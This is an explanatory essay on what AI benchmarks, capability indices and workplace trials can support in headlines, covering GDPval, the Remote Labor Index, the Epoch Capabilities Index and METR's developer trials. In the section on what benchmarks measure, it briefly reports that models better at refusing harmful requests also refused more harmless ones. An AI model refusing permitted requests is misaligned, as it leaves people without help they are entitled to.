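Two papers from October 2025 measured how well AI did on real professional work and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, found that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, found that AI agents performed "near the floor".

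| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with 220 in the public set | 240 projects |
| Median human time | 2.3 hours (public set) | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert in the occupation rates the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's, without being told which is which | An evaluator judges that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it |
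| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The median for GDPval comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). The average for the full set is higher, at seven hours, because some tasks take weeks.

Task length explains only part of the difference between the scores. With METR's usual β of 0.6, a model that scores 47.6% on 2.3-hour tasks would score about 19% on 11.5-hour tasks. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%, so the kind of work or the standard of judging probably matters too. The 19% figure is only a rough guide because it is based on the median task length, not the length of each task, and on a β from software tasks.

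The two benchmarks cover different kinds of work. OpenAI chose sectors by their share of US GDP, then picked mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Each task comes with the full context and requires a document, spreadsheet or similar product. The Remote Labor Index took its categories from the freelance website Upwork and includes animation, architecture, product design and video. Mazeika and colleagues say earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did relatively well. They also excluded some work that would have been awkward to judge on their evaluation website, including back-end programming, and this exclusion may have lowered the scores.

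Both papers make broader claims than their samples support. Mazeika and colleagues say their result shows that most economically valuable remote work is far beyond AI agents, but the projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks leave out work that requires communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. GDPval's 47.6% therefore can't support a headline that AI does half of professional work as well as an expert.

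The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly since then, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the new record to Anthropic's Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The previous best was 4.17%, so most of the rise came from the newest models. The Decoder's headline would be more accurate as "16 percent of projects in a freelance benchmark", since nobody has tested the agents on a random sample of freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has a similarly broad title.

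GDPval's 47.6% is the score of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, so it shouldn't be compared with the Remote Labor Index's 2026 scores. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly on GDPval. This can be the same progress as METR's exponential growth, measured on a percentage scale. With a β of 0.6, each doubling of a model's horizon adds about 15 percentage points to its score when the score is near 50%. If the horizon doubled at a steady rate, the score would therefore look like a straight line until it levelled off close to 100%.

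In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful at work. They also warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over whole digital professions. Similar limits are sensible for both headlines. In the pessimistic case, a low score on complete projects doesn't show that AI is of little use for parts of them.

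### Human time and success across occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of human task time and AI success. It used more than 6,000 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. The researchers wrote realistic examples of the tasks and gave them to 41 language models. Workers with relevant experience then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits, and estimated how long a person would need to do the task.

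Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers were acceptable. Longer tasks were only slightly harder, with the success rate falling about 6.6 percentage points for a task ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data in the same way, the slope was four times as steep. They think the main reason may be that METR's tasks are more clear-cut, with answers that are right or wrong.

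They also calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is faster than most of METR's estimates. A journalist could easily turn this into "AI is improving even faster outside software", but the flat slope produces much of that speed. In their data, frontier models went from 60% to 70% success on tasks of about 1.5 hours in roughly 15 months. We can convert that gain into doublings using each slope:

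1. On the log-odds scale, going from 60% to 70% is a rise of 0.44.
2. In this study, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.27, so the rise offsets 0.44/0.27, or 1.6, tenfold increases. That is 5.4 doublings, or one every 2.8 months.
3. With the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, the same rise offsets 0.41 tenfold increases. That is 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months.

The same ten-point improvement therefore gives a doubling time of either three months or eleven. If success didn't depend on length at all, any improvement would give a doubling time of zero. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report changes in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. METR's rule would also exclude this data, because a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in length is a β of about 0.08, well below the cutoff of 0.25.

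Results vary as much between fields as between benchmarks. Success rates ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical work, so the second figure doesn't show that models can do physical repairs. They kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. In about half of the 22 job families, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success.

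The study is also limited because each prompt contained all the information needed and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Some tasks supposedly take people days or weeks, and a 700-word answer probably could not always replace that much work. If evaluators were judging a summary of the work instead of the work itself, that would help explain why longer tasks seemed hardly any harder. Mertens and colleagues did ask evaluators to confirm that the examples were realistic, and they argue that a word limit should have hurt long tasks most. Still, "acceptable answers to text-based work tasks" describes the result better than "automated jobs".

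### Which kinds of work are missing

These studies support the claim that AI systems have improved rapidly in most of the domains where researchers have measured them, though both ability and speed of improvement vary widely by domain. They don't support a single doubling time for AI. Doubling times range from about two months for some benchmarks to 20 months for Tesla's software, and a doubling time is the wrong measure for video questions and many office tasks.

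"Most of the domains" also means most of the domains that somebody chose to measure. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that its nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Mertens and colleagues found success rates of 56% on management tasks and 65% on healthcare practitioners' tasks, but these are text-based tasks with all the information supplied. A nurse also has to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a manager has to settle a dispute between two employees who give different accounts of it. None of these studies measured how well AI does such work or how fast it is improving, so a headline about "all jobs" or "human work" would be partly a guess.

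## Combined indices and the case for broader claims

Studies of separate domains find different rates of progress. A combined index estimates one capability score from results on many benchmarks, which gives a headline writer a single trend to report. If the models that do best on one benchmark also tend to do best on the others, a headline about "AI capabilities" could fairly summarize the evidence.

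### Why a broad headline might be justified

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding.

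Agreement this strong lets researchers predict results on tests they haven't run. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Four of them, including GDPval, stand in for paid work or long tasks with tools. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of these four from their average on the other eleven benchmarks, and the averages accounted for 77% of the variation. The prediction was easier because the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks. Even so, a company that had never run GDPval could have guessed fairly well which models would lead on it.

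Combined indices provide the kind of evidence needed to extrapolate to other benchmarks, which METR's suite can't provide alone. The benchmarks come from many different groups, so one group's choice of tasks doesn't explain why the results agree. A headline that mentioned only software would leave out the known finding that models that are better at software are mostly better at maths and science questions too.

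### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces these scores to one number per model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote. They assume that a model's score depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

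- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function that METR also uses.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In Epoch AI's index, a benchmark's difficulty is estimated from models' scores, so a benchmark is difficult if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. In *Interpreting ECI*, for example, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock maths contest but only 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

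Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives values for two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |

With these values, we can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 72% on ARC-AGI and model Y scores 39% on WeirdML.

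1. The log-odds of 72% are 0.94. Dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 4.5, so X is 4.5 points above the difficulty, at about 150.
2. The log-odds of 39% are −0.45. Dividing by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives −5.6, so Y is at about 140.

X therefore leads by 10 points. In the real index, Epoch AI requires at least four informative scores per model and estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at the same time.

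Suppose that X also takes WeirdML and scores 40% instead of the expected 59%. One number can't match both results. A least-squares fit puts X at about 148, which implies 56% on WeirdML and 65% on ARC-AGI, so the index overstates X's ability on WeirdML and understates it on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues found real cases of this. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. For Google's Gemini models, the pattern was roughly the reverse.

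The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other score is relative to those two. The index also has no human reference group. It reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models, which Epoch AI warns isn't the same as how difficult they are for people. A rising index therefore can't support a headline that AI has reached human level at anything.

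The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, as with any average. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models and questions would be the same. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### The claim that progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is a good test of a broad headline because the title names no tasks. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the trend depends on the 17 that set a new record on the index when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 models and estimated from the data where the lines meet.

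| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The page's summary rounds the speed-up to 90%. The evidence that there was a speed-up is fairly strong, since two lines fit better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets on a test that penalizes extra complexity, but its size is much less certain. The early scores are also imprecise. The original GPT-4's score has an interval from 115 to 133, wider than the whole gain from GPT-4's release to the end of 2024.

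This kind of analysis can show a speed-up where none exists. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also starting in spring 2024. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a new index of maths benchmarks. Separate trend lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, usually fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no sign of speeding up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working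 code and doesn't allow outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

Epoch AI adds that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline numbers. This could apply even to an index of around 40 benchmarks, including common-sense questions, desktop computer use and a creative-writing test, because a benchmark only separates models that are near its own difficulty. Nearly all recent models do well on easy language benchmarks such as HellaSwag, so these reveal little about them, and FrontierMath is too hard to reveal much about early models. The index therefore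 relies partly on different kinds of task before and after the break, although its scale treats them as one ability.

A forum post, *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that equal steps on the index may not be equal improvements in capability, just as the step from 85 to 100 in IQ needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The best models scored about 127 when progress appeared to speed up. If each point above 127 stood for about half as much improvement as a point below it, there would have been no acceleration. The size of the points depends on the assumed logistic curve, and the scores alone don't prove that the curve is right. The models' rankings don't depend on the size of the points, but the claim that progress became "twice as fast" does.

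The time horizon helps somewhat here because it is measured in hours of human work. Its growth also sped up in 2024, but by only 40% according to Epoch AI. The headline "Progress on maths and coding benchmarks has sped up since 2024" is therefore well supported. "AI progress has doubled in speed" is less so, because the doubling depends on the unit used and Epoch AI itself doubts that the speed-up applies to AI progress in general.

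### Tests of whether one capability lies behind the scores

Zhu tested the assumption of a single capability on a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the results, which is unusual in this field. Because of this, the failed tests are as informative as the passed ones.

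The first test was factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could explain why many scores vary together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Only that factor met the standard rule for deciding how many to keep. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate group under this rule, so the test gave no reason to treat professional work as a distinct capability.

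The second test, prediction, had a different result. Using three factors instead of one average raised the share of variation explained on the work benchmarks from 77% to 81%, a small improvement whose confidence interval excluded zero. The improvement also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, so the scores contain information that one index omits and that isn't specific to paid work. The single average did better with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. Zhu's results support one index as a good but incomplete summary of these benchmarks.

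In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. If these labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. After excluding eight benchmarks with saturation or formatting problems, they found that, for capabilities other than summarization, benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label.

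The results on individual questions were similar. Desai and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, one with a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair and one with a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The two reasoning benchmarks were therefore no more alike than the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

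One could read this as strong support for a general capability, but it is also a reason to be wary of headlines that seem narrower. If reasoning benchmarks can't separate reasoning from knowledge, "AI reasoning is improving" is no more precise than "AI capabilities are improving", even though it sounds more careful. Naming the tasks, such as maths problems or multiple-choice science questions, is safer than naming a mental ability.

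The agreement didn't extend to safety. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often disagreed with other benchmarks with the same label. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A headline based on a capability index therefore shouldn't say that AI systems are getting better in every respect.

Researchers also disagree about how many capabilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, notes that earlier studies found one, two or three, and attributes the differences to changes in the models tested and to collections of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. Zhu cites another study that found eight. The number matters when some capabilities are further along than others, because a single index would hide the gap between them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities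 Index* (2026) splits the index into four axes and adds human scores. The best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis around summer 2026, while human experts still led on the fluid intelligence axis.

### What correlation leaves open

Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even if the abilities they measure have nothing to do with each other. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are strongly correlated across a primary school because both increase with age. Release date can have the same effect on AI benchmarks, because newer models tend to be better at most things.

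A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's scores in two domains are:

A = T + e₁ and B = T + e₂

T is the part that rises with release date. The other terms, e₁ and e₂, are the model's own strengths and weaknesses in each domain, which are unrelated to T and to each other. If e₁ and e₂ have the same variance, the correlation between A and B is:

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

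Suppose models' scores on two benchmarks depend on their release dates and on individual strengths that are unrelated between the benchmarks. If release dates produce three times as much variance as individual strengths, the correlation between the scores is 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73. Yet for two models released on the same day, a better score on one benchmark would not help predict the score on the other. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, because benchmarks whose results span many years tend to agree more.

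Zhu tried to measure the effect by removing the part of every score that release date could predict. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is unclear, but a large common factor remained. Shared improvement over time probably explains only part of why benchmarks agree.

The reason scores rose together matters mainly when a writer extends a headline about past progress to work that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes two possibilities. Companies may improve their models separately in each domain, for instance by buying training data for it, or there may be an underlying general capability. If companies improve each domain separately, one that they ignore could stand still while the index rises. If there is a general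 capability, the ignored domain should improve as well. Correlations among the domains that companies work on are compatible with both possibilities.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether two domains improve at the same speed. If four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in one domain and 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in another, the correlation is 1, but the second domain improves a tenth as fast in percentage points. So high correlations are consistent with the very different doubling times for software tasks and Tesla's driving software.

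Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they score answers. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that used multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a key, or free answers judged by another AI model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-answer refusal benchmarks. Part of what looks like general capability may be skill at answering in a particular format.

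The largest gap in these collections comes from the benchmarks they exclude. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human judges or more than one exchange with the model, to keep the study affordable. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it omits benchmarks that rank models by people's preferences between their answers. Both decisions are sensible, but they remove some of the same work, such as a long conversation with a client whose satisfaction is the only measure of success. This is one reason a high correlation doesn't justify conceptualization, the step from the benchmarks to the ability named in the headline.

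### The cost of claiming too little

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argues against making the narrowest possible claim, a habit these objections might encourage. He thought that researchers trying to counter hype about language technology had made many misleading statements about its limits. For example, they kept citing a 2017 demonstration that a distracting sentence could fool reading-comprehension systems, without saying that newer systems performed much better.

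Bowman argues that understating AI progress has harmful consequences. Researchers who say that a system doesn't work lose credibility when people can see that it does, and they then have less influence over the harm it causes, such as when a company uses a biased model to screen job applicants. Understating progress also leaves governments and the public less time to prepare for more capable systems. Overstating it can waste money and cause needless alarm, but it isn't obvious that these harms are always larger than those of understating it.

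Forecasts of AI have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Because this comparison uses benchmarks, it is weaker evidence that experts underestimate AI's effects on jobs or the economy. Ho and colleagues found a smaller underestimate when they extended the trend in their index from September 2024. The straight line fell slightly short of the next year's models because reasoning models arrived just after that date.

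Writers understated capability in Bowman's example because they dropped the scope, and nothing above shows that scoping itself causes understatement. It is still true that reading-comprehension systems from 2017 were easy to distract, but the broader claim that "language models are easy to distract" became misleading as models improved. Claims about failure need to specify systems and dates as much as claims about success do.

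Readers can still take a well-scoped claim to mean that AI is improving only on the tasks it names. "The time horizon on software tasks doubled every seven months" doesn't cover medicine, but someone might conclude from it that AI isn't improving there. That conclusion needs its own evidence. A writer can discourage it by saying whether progress in other fields was slower or nobody measured it.

A scope narrower than the results understates the evidence. A writer who has only the results from METR's original suite should say "software tasks". One who also has Epoch AI's correlations and Zhu's predictions can say that AI models have improved together on most of the maths, coding, science and reasoning benchmarks that researchers track. Narrowing that claim to "software" would be inaccurate, though less so than widening it to "everything".

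## What trials and workplace records can support

Time horizons, combined indices, and scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all measure what AI systems produce by themselves. At work, a person usually chooses what to give the AI, explains the task, checks the result and fixes or replaces it. A headline that goes from "AI can complete longer tasks" to "people get more done" therefore needs evidence about people using AI.

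### Why the two trends can differ

Suppose a task takes a person T hours without AI. With AI, they spend c hours on instructions and checking. The AI succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the whole task themselves. The expected time with AI is:

c + (1 − p)T

If T is 2 hours, c is 1.2 hours and p is 50%, the expected time with AI is 2.2 hours, 10% longer than without it. If the AI's time horizon then doubles, p rises to about 65% on METR's curve with a β of 0.6, and the expected time falls to 1.9 hours, 5% less than without AI. Doubling the horizon therefore cuts the person's time by only about 14%. Even an AI that never failed would leave 1.2 hours of work, unless the person also spent less time instructing and checking it.

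A randomized trial can measure the overall effect of AI directly. Chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so differences in skill and difficulty tend to even out. Workplace records cover many more people over longer periods, but workers usually choose when to use AI, and researchers have to estimate what those workers would have produced without it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

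Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't inflate the results by splitting one job into several when using AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

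| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the developers' forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Correcting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

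The interval nearly reaches zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is weaker than the evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect. In a post about communicating the study, METR (2025) said the misjudgement was also more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They were wrong about the difference AI made, which is a good reason to be careful with headlines based on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

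Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's work.

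This result is compatible with METR's time horizons, which measure what an AI could finish alone. This trial measured whether having AI available saved time for people who were already very good at the work. The developers knew their code far better than the contractors who set METR's human times, and their work had to satisfy a project's reviewers, a stricter standard than passing automatic tests.

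### What the trial did not show

In an appendix, Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their evidence does not support:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers.
- AI does not speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will not soon speed up developers in this same setting.
- No better way of using existing AI would speed up these developers.
- Developers with much more experience of using AI would not be faster.
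- AI does not speed up these developers on any task.

Each conclusion drops or widens a different part of the claim, such as the people, the field or the period. The headline "AI makes programmers slower" implies the first conclusion, and many readers would infer several of the others. A better headline is "Early-2025 AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well".

The trial also can't show a trend, because it measured the effect only once. METR would have to repeat it with newer AI but similar people and tasks.

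### Why METR redesigned the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it was redesigning the experiment because the results were no longer a reliable measure of how much AI helped.

The main problem was that many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

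A made-up example shows how this can hide a trend. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The saving across all ten is 38%, but if the developer submits only the six, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Now suppose AI improves so that it saves 80% on seven tasks, and the developer submits only the remaining three. The saving across all ten has risen to 59%, but the trial still measures 10%.

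METR's raw results suggested an improvement. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two trials differed in pay and in which developers and tasks were missing, so the 19% slowdown in the first and the returning developers' 18% speedup in the second aren't comparable points on a trend.

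METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on interviews with participants. It calls the trial data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It also thinks the estimates are probably too low, since the tasks missing from the trial were ones where developers expected AI to help most.

Measuring time raised other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the group without AI.

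METR is considering several new designs, each with its own limits. If METR gave every developer the same tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks might be less like their real work. If METR randomly chose which developers used AI for everything, developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join.

### One company's attempt to double output

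Researchers can study workplace records without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging adds it to the project. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

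The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This increase includes the effects of everything that changed at the company, not only the use of AI.

To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% after adopting AI, while that of comparable coworkers rises by 20%, the estimated effect is a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

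| What a headline could report | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including months with none | 2.31 times baseline |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times baseline |
| Main estimate of AI's effect at April 2026 usage | 1.46 times |
| Immediate effect when a developer starts using AI | About 1.12 times |
| Pull requests handled per reviewer | 2.0 times baseline |

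The first two figures accurately show whether the company met its target, but they don't measure how much AI helped. Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers may use it more. When He and colleagues estimated a single average effect of adoption, different methods gave increases from about 14% to 42%.

They found little sign that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers undid merged changes didn't rise, but that rate wouldn't reveal code that is merely hard to maintain. "Developers merged twice as many pull requests" is therefore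 a safer claim than "developers became twice as productive".

These records are also poor evidence of a trend in AI capability. He and colleagues tried to measure whether output jumped after three new Claude models came out. As a check, they tested for a jump after August 2025, when there was no such release, and found one as large as those after the real releases. Developers were using AI more each month while the models improved, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

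The company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues say their estimates are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI was less useful on large, mature projects.

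### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-users" might have been using AI privately.

The study covered three kinds of tool, which arrived in this order: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

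| Outcome | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A writer could use the same study to report that AI multiplies programmers' output by 17 or that it increases software releases by 30%. An MIT Sloan article avoided such selective reporting by giving the 180% rise in coding activity together with the 50% rise in projects and the 30% rise in releases.

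The choice of outcome affects the trend as well as the level, and progress looks much faster when measured by commits than by releases. With autocomplete alone, commits were about 1.4 times the level without AI, and releases were 1.1 times. With all three tools, commits doubled to 2.8 times the level without AI, but releases rose only about 18%, to 1.3 times.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. More code doesn't produce much more finished software if people still have to review it and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, with equal weights on code x and human effort h, output is:

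y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the example shows how a very large increase at one stage can become a small increase at the end. If future AI also took over review, the bottleneck could move or disappear.

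Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

The study is limited because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, although the researchers matched them on earlier activity and tested their method on non-AI tools. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only from indirect signs such as ratings and downloads.

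### Uplift on old tasks, new tasks and value

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheaper. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure the resulting productivity gain, or "uplift":

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much longer their current work would take without AI.
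- **Uplift in value** is how much more valuable their total output has become.

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

1. The old work took 8 hours and would now take 6, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6 − 1, or 33%.
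2. The new work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8 − 1, or 50%.
3. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, so uplift in value is 41%.

The gap between measures of productivity gain widens as AI gets better at one task. In METR's example, if a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. A headline that says only "AI raises productivity" could mean any of the three.

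Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that uplift in value lies between the other two under certain conditions. One condition is that people divide their time to get the most value. To do that, they must know how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in METR's first trial didn't know this. METR therefore warns that the order could be different in practice.

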